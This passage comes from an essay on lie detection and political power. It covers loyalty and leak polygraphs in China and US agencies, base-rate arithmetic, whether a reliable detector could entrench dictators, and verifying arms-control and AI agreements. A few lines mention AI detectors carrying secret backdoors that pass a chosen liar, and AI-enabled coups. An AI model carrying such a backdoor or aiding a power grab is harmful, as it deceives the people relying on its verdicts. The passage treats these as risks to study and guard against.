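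The Hefei device probably couldn't do what the institute claimed. Concentration isn't the same as loyalty, since a loyal member may find the material boring and a critic may read it very carefully. To check whether the scores tracked loyalty, the researchers would have needed some independent way to know which members were disloyal. The 43 people tested were colleagues who knew their employer was watching them, so they were unlikely to admit disloyalty.

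### Hunting for leakers in Washington

The evidence is much stronger for the American cases from 2025 and 2026, because the agencies confirmed some of them. These cases all involved ordinary polygraphs, since the Pentagon's AI version is still in development. In April 2025 the FBI told NPR that it was using polygraphs to find staff who might have leaked to the press (Michigan Public, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security had started testing for leaks the month before, and Stars and Stripes (2025) cites reports that dozens of employees at FEMA, the department's disaster agency, had taken the tests. At least one FEMA official went on leave and was escorted out of the building, according to TAG24's *Department of Homeland Security staffers given lie detector tests over leaking concerns*.

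The motive for these tests is harder to establish than the fact that they took place. A government may have good reason to look for someone who reveals the time and place of a police raid, but testing people because they embarrassed a minister or criticised their boss is different. The FBI said the leaks could have damaged its security protocols, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *FBI is the latest agency to deploy polygraph testing in leak investigations*. But Axios' *Trump's paranoid security state* (2025) describes some of the news stories that led to tests of senior agents as "fairly innocuous". Six government workers told Reuters that managers in several departments had ordered tests after leaks of unclassified information, as quoted in *Trump Administration Using Polygraphs to Investigate Unclassified Leaks*.

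The clearest allegation of a loyalty test comes from anonymous sources. HR Grapevine's *'Personnel polygraphs'* (2025) relays a New York Times report that the FBI had used polygraphs to identify employees who criticised its leaders or seemed disloyal, and had questioned dozens of people. If the report is right, the FBI used the test against dissent among its own staff, even if it also had real leaks to investigate.

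Three senior Democrats in Congress wrote to the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, after the acting director of the US cybersecurity agency failed a polygraph and the department put members of his staff on leave (Thompson, Himes and Swalwell 2025). They accused Noem of routinely testing employees to find out who had given journalists information that embarrassed her. The three are her political opponents and have an interest in making her look bad, but if their account is fair, the consequences of a failed test depended on rank. Failing could end a junior employee's career, whereas the department responded to the director's failure by acting against his staff.

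Pentagon officials drafted a plan for random polygraphs, which was still awaiting approval in October 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). By September 2026, investigators had tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*), about 3% of its 1,500 to 2,000 people (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks*). If one of the 50 was the leaker, the test would flag about eight innocent staff members, even on the favourable estimate by Honts and colleagues that it passes 84% of truthful people.

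In November 2026 the Justice Department threatened its own top officials with lie detector tests, according to *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026). Making such a threat takes almost no effort, and it may work even if nobody is tested.

### Confessions and silence

In an experimental method called the bogus pipeline, psychologists connect people to an impressive-looking machine and convince them, falsely, that it can read their true attitudes. To make the machine convincing, the experimenters may secretly obtain a person's answers to an earlier questionnaire and have it appear to detect those answers.

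Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced the method, which uses a fake lie detector, in 1971. In an experiment published that year, Sigall and Richard Page found that white American students described Black Americans less favourably when they thought the machine would expose a false answer. In 1978, Barbara Quigley-Fernandez and James Tedeschi arranged for people to receive the answers to a test in advance, and more of them admitted it when connected to the fake machine. In 1993, Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed 31 published reports and found that the method reliably made people give fewer answers meant to make themselves look good.

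An interrogator could therefore learn something from a machine that measures nothing, as long as the suspect believes in it. The Scientist's *Pseudoscience Applied to Scientists* sums up the National Research Council's review of the polygraph in this way, as a good method for tricking naive people into blurting out the truth and not much else. (That is harsher than the council's own conclusion.)

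The experiments probably overstate how well this would work on dissidents. A student who admits to a prejudice risks some embarrassment, but someone who admits to organising a protest may go to prison, so they have much more reason to keep lying. Some of the confessions will also be false, like those of the innocent people who confessed to a theft after seeing a fake polygraph reading, though police who only need a signed statement may accept them anyway.

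People can also respond by keeping quiet. A former head of an FBI field office told reporters that the leak tests had put morale "in the toilet" and that people were "trying to keep their heads down". This caution may protect a secret investigation if it keeps agents from talking to journalists, but not if it stops them from telling superiors about misconduct. Defense One's *The Trump administration’s lie-detector campaign is more likely to hurt than help* (2025), an opinion piece by a CIA veteran who took about a dozen polygraphs, warns that the tests may discourage candour inside agencies.

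In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this effect the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Citizens who believe the state's AI can monitor everything will censor themselves, even if it can monitor very little.

### Cover for a decision already taken

Officials can also use a lie detector's result to justify what they already wanted to do. Baesler argues that American security agencies never worked out what made an employee trustworthy, and that the polygraph gave them grounds to dismiss or reject people anyway. In 1973, after 25 years of testing people, the CIA admitted in an internal history that a precise yardstick for judging someone's reliability "continued to be elusive".

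States can also use lie detection to clear someone publicly. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers, a CIA pilot, and after his release in 1962 some American officials doubted his story. The CIA, worried about its reputation, insisted that he was innocent. An official inquiry then announced that Powers had volunteered for a polygraph and shown no sign of lying. But Powers recalled that he had shouted in frustration that he would take a lie detector test, regretted it at once, and felt trapped when his questioners accepted.

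AI could make this kind of cover more convincing, because a score from secret software seems neutral and a defendant can't cross-examine it. Covid health codes in China were supposed to show a risk of infection, but during a 2022 banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red so that they couldn't travel to protest. An official with access to a lie detector's settings could just as easily make a rival fail. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, calls polygraph tests more theatre than fact and is wary of how certain their results can appear.

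### Why inaccuracy doesn't protect dissidents

Even a lie detector with a 25% error rate could be dangerous. Suppose a regime has 10,000 officials, of whom 500 secretly oppose it, and it decides to dismiss 1,000. It could pick them at random from all the officials or only from those a lie detector flags. In the table, each detector is equally accurate with liars and honest people.

| How the regime picks 1,000 officials | Opponents dismissed | Loyal officials dismissed |
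|---|---|---|
| From all 10,000 | 50 | 950 |
| From those flagged by a 60% detector | 73 | 927 |
| From those flagged by a 75% detector | 136 | 864 |
| From those flagged by a 90% detector | 321 | 679 |

The 75% detector almost triples the number of opponents removed, although six out of seven victims are still loyal. Whether the regime accepts this depends on how bad it thinks losing a loyal official is compared with keeping an opponent. If it thinks the loss is a tenth as bad, then by the C ÷ (B + C) rule it should dismiss anyone with more than a 9% chance of being an opponent. A flag from the 75% detector raises that chance from 5% to about 14%, so the regime would act on it.

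A regime needs people to run its ministries, so it can't dismiss every official, even if it cares so little about the loyal ones that it would otherwise have reason to. A weak lie detector at least helps it choose whom to dismiss.

### What false accusations cost a regime

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian think errors are a much bigger problem for dictators than this suggests. Their main point is that active dissidents are so rare that even a very accurate system would flag mostly harmless people, and the police would have to ignore most alerts or waste time on them. They call the choice between false alarms and missed opponents the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI can't remove it, partly because citizens learn what the system looks for and local officials manipulate the data to please their superiors.

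Punishing loyal people also makes enemies of them. In my example, the regime loses 864 loyal officials by using the 75% detector, and their colleagues learn that loyalty won't protect them. The CIA had a mild version of this problem. Sullivan recalls managers in the 1980s telling examiners that everyone who came in was lying and that their job was to find out how much. Complaints rose sharply, and the agency fired seven examiners for rigging tests so that people would pass. After Ames's arrest in 1994, examiners became so afraid of missing another spy that, in Sullivan's view, an honest person had no better chance of passing than a dishonest one. Good applicants gave up waiting and took other jobs.

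Sullivan adds that as false positives increased, people stopped believing in the polygraph, which made it less effective. Such disbelief is a serious weakness in any strategy that depends on fear, which is why Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend publicising the failures of authoritarian AI. But publicising failures doesn't always work. Stephen Fienberg, who led the National Research Council's panel, was surprised when the US Department of Defense cited the panel's critical report to support possibly giving more polygraph tests.

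These problems may weaken the regime, but they don't protect the person who has just failed the test. Anastasopoulos and Lian's own examples show this. Public anger over China's Covid controls, including wrongly assigned red codes, helped force the government to relax them in December 2022, but the police still detained some of the protesters. Iran's street cameras failed to make women wear the hijab, and the government survived the January 2026 uprising by shooting people.

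### Does AI lie detection add anything?

Secret police can find critics without lie detection. Informers report what people say when they feel safe. Russia's interception system, SORM, records calls and text messages, and The Insider reports that software now transcribes the calls so that the security services can search them. Private messages to a friend are usually better evidence of a suspect's politics than the suspect's skin temperature during an interrogation, and the police can read them without revealing their suspicions.

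These tools also have problems. Only about 7% of Russia's 15 million surveillance cameras were connected to AI as of May 2026. The FSB, Russia's security service, ordered a system called Pauk ("spider") to identify activists from news reports and predict protests, but the contractor failed to deliver it. Even so, the general methods are proven, so to be useful, a lie detector would have to work better than they do, not just better than picking people at random.

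Lie detection could be most useful against people who have left no evidence of dissent, such as an official who dislikes the government but has never told anyone. It might also help the police check whether an informer is making things up. AI could matter mainly because it is cheap. The CIA planned to test all its employees every five years but never could, because it didn't have enough examiners. Software would remove much of that limit.

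To show that AI lie detection helps a state find opponents it would otherwise miss, a researcher would need the detector's verdicts, recorded before anyone knew the truth, and independent evidence of who turned out to be an opponent. Both might come from police files that leak or become public after a regime falls. The researcher could then check whether the detector identified opponents whom informers and intercepted messages had missed, and how many loyal people it wrongly flagged.

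A second comparison would separate the effect of a detector's accuracy from the effect of suspects' fear of it. Interrogators would question some suspects with a working detector, some with a fake one and some with none, and researchers would count only the confessions that other evidence confirmed. Testing this on real dissidents would be unethical, but researchers could start with volunteers in a staged theft. If the fake detector produced as many true confessions as the working one, a more accurate algorithm would not help police in interrogations unless it also made suspects more likely to believe that the detector works.

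## What would a reliable lie detector change in politics?

No lie detector is reliable enough to expose a plot or vet a president, and it isn't clear that one ever will be. But suppose a device could tell, almost without error, whether people believed what they were saying, even if they were unwilling and well prepared. It could judge even a one-word denial. It couldn't reveal thoughts nobody asked about or tell whether a sincere belief was true.

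Some people fear that such a device would let dictators rule forever. Others hope it would keep dishonest people out of power.

### How it could stop a revolt

People who oppose a dictator usually pretend to support him. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. It hides opponents from the ruler and from each other, so each may think few others agree. Kuran used it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

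Suppose ten officers all want the ruler gone, and he orders them to shoot protesters. The first officer will refuse even if nobody else does. The second will refuse if one colleague already has, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first refuses, the other nine will follow. But if the second officer is away that day, the first refuses alone, because the third needs two refusals and has seen only one.

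The ruler could therefore prevent this mutiny by removing one officer out of ten. At present he can't tell which one, because all ten claim to be loyal. With a reliable detector, he could question them at every step from private doubt to joint action:

| Step | Question that would expose it |
|---|---|
| An officer starts to doubt the ruler | "Do you support the president?" |
| He looks for colleagues who agree | "Has anyone criticised the president to you?" |
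| They agree to act together | "Do you know of any plan to remove him?" |
| Soldiers decide whether to obey | "Would you shoot at a crowd if ordered to?" |

Asking officers about their colleagues may do the most damage. Today a loyal officer can ignore a friend's careless remark. If he faced regular lie detector tests, he would have to report the remark or fail his next test, so confiding in anyone would be dangerous.

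The ruler wouldn't need to test everyone at once. Suppose he questions a random share *q* of his officers each month, and *n* of them plot for *m* months. The chance that he never questions a plotter is:

chance of staying hidden = (1 − q)^(n × m)

If a ruler questions 5% of officers a month, a group of ten plotters has a 21% chance of staying hidden for three months. A group of twenty has a 0.2% chance of staying hidden for six months.

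Some people might refuse to answer. The economist David Friedman, who has written fiction about a society with magical lie detection, points out that torture would get information more effectively, because the torturer could check each answer. He adds that the public might object less to torture, since an innocent suspect could end it by saying they were innocent.

A reliable lie detector would also expose people who secretly disobey. Oskar Schindler saved more than 1,000 Jews from the Nazis, partly by lying to officials. He could hardly have done so if the officials had been able to detect his lies.

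This picture has two weaknesses. First, plotters could use a detector too, if they could get one. They mainly fear informers, and they could ask each recruit, "Will you report us?" This would make recruiting safer, but it wouldn't protect them from the ruler's random tests. Second, a ruler who tests a whole army needs examiners, and they would find out how unpopular he is. If most officers oppose him, he can't dismiss them all, and if the results leaked, every opponent would learn that they were in the majority. Software that showed the results only to the ruler would reduce that risk.

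### Could a dictatorship last forever?

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that totalitarian states have typically fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession. A reliable detector would help a ruler prevent the last two, but it would do little to stop foreign armies, which ended Nazi rule.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who later wrote *The totalitarian threat* (2008), asked on Econlib (2005) whether totalitarian states were bound to be short-lived or just unlucky. He thinks how long they last depends mainly on succession. Mao Zedong's successor Deng Xiaoping, for example, let people return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state with freer rivals has to expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences. With a reliable lie detector, the ruling party could send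 a promising official abroad and question him about his beliefs when he returned.

The researcher Carl Shulman gives the Soviet Union as an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He says it collapsed because Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top despite thinking the system was terrible in many ways, and then wouldn't use violence to hold it together. A loyalty test with a reliable lie detector might have stopped Gorbachev's rise, if he already held those views and the party asked the right questions.

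But selecting only true believers is risky for a regime. Shulman worries that a regime could use AI to raise its officials' scores on a "loyalty index" and partly drive its future leaders mad in the process. He was discussing AI that changes people's beliefs, but a regime could create a similar problem by using a lie detector to exclude anyone who notices that the official ideology is wrong. It might then be safe from reformers but still ruin its economy or start a war it can't win.

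A ruler could also use the detector to get honest reports from local officials, who often hide bad news, such as a disease outbreak, because they fear punishment. Overcoming Bias' *The Future Of Lies*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes a warning from The Economist that with lie detectors, speaking truth to power "would no longer be brave: it would be unavoidable". Hanson thinks the magazine's prediction of disaster is exaggerated. A dictator who got honest reports might fix problems before they caused unrest, which would benefit his subjects in the short run but also help him stay in power.

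A small chance of permanent dictatorship at each election becomes a large one over many elections. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that democracy can't survive for a billion years if one election cycle in 50 produces a dictatorship that AI police enforce forever. At that rate, a democracy would have a 13% chance of lasting through 100 elections.

If dictatorships can end, the long-run result depends on two chances. Let *a* be the chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship during one election cycle, and *b* the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy during a period of the same length. If both chances stay constant:

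long-run share of time under dictatorship = a ÷ (a + b)

The table uses invented figures to show how a detector might change this.

| Effect of the detector | a | b | Share of time under dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Protects only democracies | 0.2% | 20% | 1% |
| Protects only dictatorships | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Protects both equally | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| Makes dictatorship permanent | 0.2% | 0% | 100% |

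If the detector protects democracies and dictatorships equally well, the share of each doesn't change, although each government lasts longer. But if dictatorship becomes permanent, making democracies safer only delays the point at which every country is a dictatorship.

Other technology could make a dictatorship permanent without lie detection. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. It warns that a ruler who replaced all these people with loyal AI systems could stay in power indefinitely, although outsiders might still remove him if he controlled only one country. A ruler with robot soldiers would not need to check whether human soldiers would obey an order to shoot, so lie detection would matter most to him while people still run the army and the government.

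### The case for testing the powerful

Supporters of mind-reading technology imagine using it on people who hold or seek power. Before an election, voters could ask each candidate, "Will you leave office if you lose?" A democratic government could ask its generals whether they were planning a coup, and could keep people with hidden aims out of powerful posts.

*Reduce AGI risks using modern lie detection technology*, a short proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this idea to researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It suggests asking them whether they are spies, and whether they would respect democratic values if AGI gave them great power. The proposal relies on a brain-scanning company's claim of more than 99% accuracy, far higher than the evidence supports.

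In an essay for Edge, the writer Sam Harris argues more broadly that deception is perhaps the principal enemy of human cooperation, ahead of violence. He imagines "zones of obligatory candor", such as courtrooms and boardrooms with detectors hidden behind the wood panelling. He thinks most people would hardly miss the freedom to lie in a job interview.

Harris accepts that the device would make mistakes, but rightly compares it with judges and juries, who make them too. A reliable detector could clear an innocent defendant who had no alibi. However, it would also pass an eyewitness who sincerely identified the wrong man, and jurors might then trust that witness more.

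Some American scholars worry that compulsory tests would violate the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves. Harris replies that courts already let the state take blood and saliva from suspects. But a lie detector, unlike a blood sample, could reveal how someone voted or what they think of the president. Unless the law strictly limited the questions, a state that could compel answers in a murder trial could also start compelling answers about politics.

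The philosopher Nick Bostrom has been more cautious than either side. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015*, he said faster progress in surveillance and lie detection might reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), but he wasn't sure.

He was still unsure nine years later, in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). He expects that technology will eventually reveal more of what people are thinking. This could be dystopian, but he also compares it to life in a small village, where everyone knows who the cheats are and a fraudster can't move on to the next victim. His instinct is to side with individuals against the state, but he says he doesn't really know which outcome would be better. The comparison is weak in one respect, because villagers can all watch each other, whereas a government may be able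 to question its citizens without having to answer their questions.

### Who asks the questions?

The political effect of a reliable lie detector depends on who gets to act on the answers. Suppose a president's staff use one to ask every general, "Would you disobey the president if a court ruled his order illegal?" A president who respects the constitution would have reason to promote the generals who honestly answer yes, while one who plans to ignore the next election would have reason to dismiss them.

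Shulman explains that democracies partly rely on soldiers who would refuse to join a coup. If officers are tested to prevent coups, an elected president with sole control of a reliable detector could use the tests to find and replace those soldiers before breaking any law, making it easier for the president to carry out a coup.

Candidates would face some pressure to take the test voluntarily. If honest candidates agreed to it, voters might assume that those who refused had something to hide. *Social consequences of a real lie detector*, a 2010 blog post about Harris's ideas, predicts calls to test the sincerity of all sorts of people. But the pressure would work only if voters punished a refusal, and a candidate's supporters might prefer to believe that the machine was biased. Voters already forgive many lies that journalists have exposed.

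A sitting leader also has a good excuse for refusing the test, since honest answers might reveal military secrets. A dictator can order his subordinates to take it and doesn't need an excuse to refuse it himself, because nobody can make him take it.

A leader who agreed to a public test might still cheat by choosing a rigged detector. Shulman warns that AI systems can contain backdoors, hidden instructions that change a system's behaviour when it receives a secret signal. A detector with a backdoor could pass one candidate however much he lied. Rival parties would each need experts they trusted to inspect the detector, and Shulman doubts that even a major power could find every flaw in a large piece of software.

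Democracies might also struggle to keep the device to themselves. Opponents of mind-reading research argue that any company that develops the technology also helps dictators, because trained staff, data and suppliers spread. They add that rulers who govern without consent have the most to gain, because they constantly need to check people's loyalty, while people who work together willingly seldom do. This seems right about loyalty tests, but powerless people who are telling the truth could also benefit, such as an innocent prisoner or a worker whose boss denies having threatened her.

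The range of people tested could also grow. In *What lies beneath* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2023), the behavioural scientist Jean-François Bonnefon suggests that organisations may first use lie detectors on outsiders, such as suppliers, because accusing them is more acceptable, and later on their own staff. A government could similarly start by testing foreign agents, then civil servants, then voters.

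### Honest people can change

A lie detector test before an election can't detect a plan the candidate hasn't formed yet, so someone who sincerely promises to give up power may pass and still refuse when the time comes. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible power grabs begin with someone who wants only a moderate amount of power. They also suggest that leaders might not think of seizing control until they see a clear opportunity.

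Suppose that five of every 100 candidates would try to stay in office illegally if they could, but only two of the five already intend to. Screening with a perfect detector would exclude those two. Three of the remaining 98 would still be dangerous, so the risk would fall from 5% to about 3%. But voters might stop watching a winner who had passed the test.

The test could also favour people who deceive themselves. Friedman notes that a talent for believing whatever is convenient would become especially valuable to politicians. A candidate who had persuaded himself that he could lose only through fraud might sincerely promise to respect any fair result, pass the test, and then reject his defeat.

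Dictators would have the same problem, since an officer who is loyal when tested may still refuse to shoot if he later sees his neighbours in the crowd. He may not know in advance what he would do. An unexpected uprising could therefore still succeed, because nobody would have planned it and soldiers would decide on the spot whether to shoot.

But a dictator can test his officers every week, while voters may get only one chance to question a candidate. Once elected, a president might refuse further tests or change the law that required them. Testing people repeatedly while they are in office would give voters some of the dictator's advantage, but only if somebody could force the president to take the tests.

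### Can dictators already do this?

Some people think the case for alarm exaggerates how much a reliable lie detector would add to a government's power. Citizens have to communicate and coordinate to overthrow a government, and modern states can already prevent much of that. Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* describes how governments use propaganda and legal control of information, and argues that AI surveillance might give them more control than twentieth-century totalitarians had. A regime that can read private messages and shoot protesters may not need a lie detector to stay in power.

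This is a good reply about street protests, but it also weakens the case for hope, because citizens who can't overthrow such a ruler probably can't make him take a lie detector test either.

The reply is less convincing about coups and succession, because surveillance can't identify a general who has never told anyone that he would refuse to shoot, or a chosen successor who secretly wants to dismantle the system. A reliable detector could expose both, as long as they already knew what they would do. In a modern dictatorship, it would therefore probably have its biggest effect on the few hundred people close enough to the ruler to replace him.

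## Could lie detection expose covert projects and verify arms-control deals?

In a 1956 memorandum for RAND, an American think tank, Lewis Bohn suggested using lie detectors to check whether countries were keeping arms-control agreements. Inspectors usually look for forbidden weapons, but Bohn wanted them to question the people who would know about such weapons. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes this approach as seeking violations "in people, not in places".

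### The Cold War proposals

The United States wanted to inspect Soviet factories and test sites, and the Soviet Union would not allow as many inspections as the Americans thought necessary. Bohn's method needed fewer visits. *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964), a review of the polygraph for the US Department of Defense, explains how it would work. Each country would give the other access to the scientists, officers and politicians whose jobs meant they would know about a secret weapons programme. Examiners would regularly question some of them, probably chosen at random. If the results suggested a violation, inspectors would ask to visit a particular site.

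Interviews might also reveal things that instruments would miss. A plan to break the agreement next year leaves little physical evidence, and a new kind of weapon may be too small for existing sensors to detect.

Gerard (1961), in *To prevent another world war*, proposed a related idea called "truth detection". He wanted anyone who spoke officially for a country, in negotiations or in public, to take a lie detector test run by technicians from a rival country or the United Nations. Bohn (1963), in *Whose Nuclear Test*, applied his own idea to a ban on nuclear tests.

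Orlansky was interested but had doubts. A test developed on Americans might not work on Russians, and leaders who misled foreigners for their country's sake might show no signs of lying. A government could also keep its leaders ignorant of a violation so that they could honestly deny it. There was no evidence that the Soviet Union would like interviews any better than factory visits, and a senior Soviet judge had recently called lie detectors loathsome to his country's legal ideals.

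Nobody knew how accurate the tests were. The Department of Defense had given about 200,000 of them in ten years without collecting the data needed to find out. Orlansky recommended a research programme that would cover the tests' use in arms control.

It isn't clear why governments dropped the idea, but satellites probably made it less urgent. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare two rounds of US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles. The first failed in 1964, but the second produced an agreement in 1972 because by then each side could use satellites to count the other's missiles without asking permission. Satellites can't photograph a plan or see inside a laboratory, though, so they didn't fully solve Bohn's problem.

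### What interviews could have shown in Iraq

Iraq before the 2003 invasion is a useful test case because investigators later learned the truth. The United States believed Iraq was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman explain that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

The table imagines how four people would have done on a perfect lie detector.

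| Person | Question | Answer | Detector's verdict | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafid al-Janabi, an engineer who had fled to Germany | Did you work on mobile germ-weapon laboratories? | Yes | Lying | He invented them |
| A scientist from one of the old programmes | Are you working on banned weapons? | No | Honest | The work had stopped |
| A general who believed the rumours | Does Iraq have chemical weapons? | Yes | Honest | It had none |
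| Saddam Hussein | Will you restart the programmes after sanctions end? | No | Lying | He planned to |

Janabi, whom American intelligence called Curveball, told German officials about the laboratories after he arrived in 1999. The United States used his story at the UN in February 2003 to argue for war. The Germans did not let the CIA question him until 2004, and in 2011 he admitted he had made the story up. A good lie detector might have exposed him, but the Americans already had evidence that might have done the same. Satellite photographs showed a wall blocking the route he said the trucks used, but analysts assumed the Iraqis had put it there to deceive them.

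The general would have been more of a problem, because Saddam had encouraged the belief that he still had secret weapons, and some of his own generals learned only in December 2002 that he didn't. A perfect detector would have confirmed that they believed what they said, which American officials could easily have mistaken for proof that the weapons existed. To separate knowledge from rumour, the examiner would have had to ask how they knew, with questions such as "Have you seen a chemical shell since 1996?"

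The scientist's answer would have been the most valuable. Coe and Vaynman report that US intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq still had weapons programmes. Because Iraq had hidden such programmes before, the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. If dozens of scientists had truthfully denied that the work continued, and a detector that Washington trusted had supported their denials, the agencies would have had evidence that the programmes had stopped.

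But Saddam's answer could have undone much of that reassurance. A country can keep an agreement today and still intend to break it later. A detector that revealed such an intention might have led to permanent monitoring or strengthened the case for invading.

### Questioning ten people instead of one

Real detectors are far from perfect, but they could still help arms inspectors. Inspectors can question many people about the same secret, and they only need to decide whether a site is worth visiting, not which individual is lying.

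Suppose they question ten employees at each site with a detector that has 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity. They raise the alarm if it flags at least six. If the detector flags each person with probability *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* flags is:

P(k) = [10! ÷ (k! × (10 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

At a guilty site where all ten people know the secret and lie about it, *p* is 0.75, and the chance of at least six flags, which trigger an alarm, is 92%. At an innocent site, *p* is 0.25 and the chance of an alarm is 2%. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by about 47, whereas a flag on one person triples the odds that the person is lying.

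If one of 200 sites is breaking the agreement, inspectors can expect about five alarms, one of them probably real. They can visit all five sites. The four compliant sites lose a day or two of work, which is much less serious than accusing four innocent people of treason.

Orlansky made a similar argument in 1962. He thought the detector's exact accuracy was not critical, because it would mainly determine how many people examiners had to question. But this depends on how many of those people know the secret:

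| Employees who know, out of ten | Average number of flags | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 92% |
| 8 | 6.5 | 77% |
| 5 | 5 | 35% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2% |

If only two people know, the other eight honestly deny everything and the test nearly fails. Questioning more people helps, but the number needed rises quickly. If a share *f* of the staff know the secret, the detector will flag on average:

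share flagged = 25% + (50% × f)

To do as well as in the first example, inspectors would need about 40 interviews if half the staff knew and about 940 if one in ten did, which is more people than many secret sites employ.

A detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity would help much more. Inspectors could treat a site as suspect if the detector flagged at least two of ten employees. They would then catch a site with two liars among the ten 93% of the time, and wrongly suspect an innocent site 9% of the time. No current detector has shown that accuracy on unfamiliar people.

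Inspectors could also choose questions that more people would have to lie about. An electrician at a secret data centre may not know that it breaks a treaty, and could honestly deny knowing of any violation. But the electrician does know where they work, so if asked "Have you worked at any data centre that isn't on this list?", they would have to lie to hide the site.

#### Shared errors and coaching

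The calculation also assumes that the detector's errors on different people are independent. Suppose instead that one innocent site in five has a brutal security chief, and the employees there are so frightened that the detector wrongly flags 65% of them, compared with 15% elsewhere. The average error rate is still 25%, but the chance of a false alarm at an innocent site rises from 2% to 15%. With 200 sites, inspectors would get about 30 false alarms instead of four.

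A government can also create shared errors on purpose by coaching everyone at a guilty site. If coaching lowers the detector's sensitivity from 75% to 50%, the chance of catching a site where all ten employees know about the project falls from 92% to 38%. If it lowers sensitivity to 25%, the detector flags liars no more often than honest people. Orlansky judged Soviet scientists at least as competent in lie detection as Americans, and a government with that expertise could let its staff practise until they passed.

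### Plans for verifying AI agreements

Some of the most detailed recent plans for verifying an international agreement concern AI. The United States and China might, for example, agree not to use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors would mainly check what known data centres were doing and make sure that nobody was hiding others.

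*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Engineers would install monitoring hardware in the data centres. The countries would also build a shared data centre, which each could inspect, to analyse confidential information without revealing it. The report also considers access to staff as a way to verify claims, but it relies mainly on hardware.

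Other plans rely more on people. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on the most advanced AI systems, lists four ways to check on developers. One is to protect whistleblowers, so that employees can credibly say whether their employer's claims are true. The others are audits, software records that are hard to falsify, and monitoring built into the hardware.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including whistleblowers and inspections of AI companies. Inspectors would interview staff, read documents and perhaps review code. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a possible solution, since employees would then not need a secret way to reach an inspector.

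#### How likely is a leak?

A large project is hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one report within a year is 63%. With 50, it is 5% in a year and 39% in ten years. The 0.1% figure is invented, and the real one would depend on how well inspectors protected and paid informants.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement for misusing customers' money.

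Large rewards would also attract people who invent stories, as Janabi did. Screening whistleblowers may be the most practical use of lie detection in arms control, because those who have escaped abroad are usually willing to talk and inspectors can question them many times. Suppose one in five whistleblowers' stories is true. If a whistleblower passes the 75%-accurate detector, the chance that the story is true rises to 43%, and if the detector flags them, it falls to 8%. Inspectors could use these results to decide which stories to check first against satellite images and sales records, though neither result would settle whether a story is true.

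#### The hidden 1.5%

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines the United States and China agreeing to slow AI development. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, the two countries would prevent cheating by tracing existing chips through sales records, moving them to licensed data centres and putting inspectors in the few factories that make new ones.

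The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. With so few chips, the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That assumption is fairly cautious, because the group estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, when the world total is equal to about 200 million.

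Lie detectors become important late in the scenario. By 2040 the two countries are very confident that no covert project exists, partly because lie detectors have improved and partly because the countries can better monitor AI without exposing private data. The group thinks the countries would probably have found such a project anyway, but is less sure. The plan therefore doesn't depend on a breakthrough in lie detection, though it would be safer with one.

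The group estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that China would have no reason to try. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain from the deal by slowing America down, even if its secret project failed. If so, a low chance of success wouldn't be enough to deter China, and the agreement would depend more on the chance of detecting the project, which good interviews could raise.

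### Chips, satellites and people

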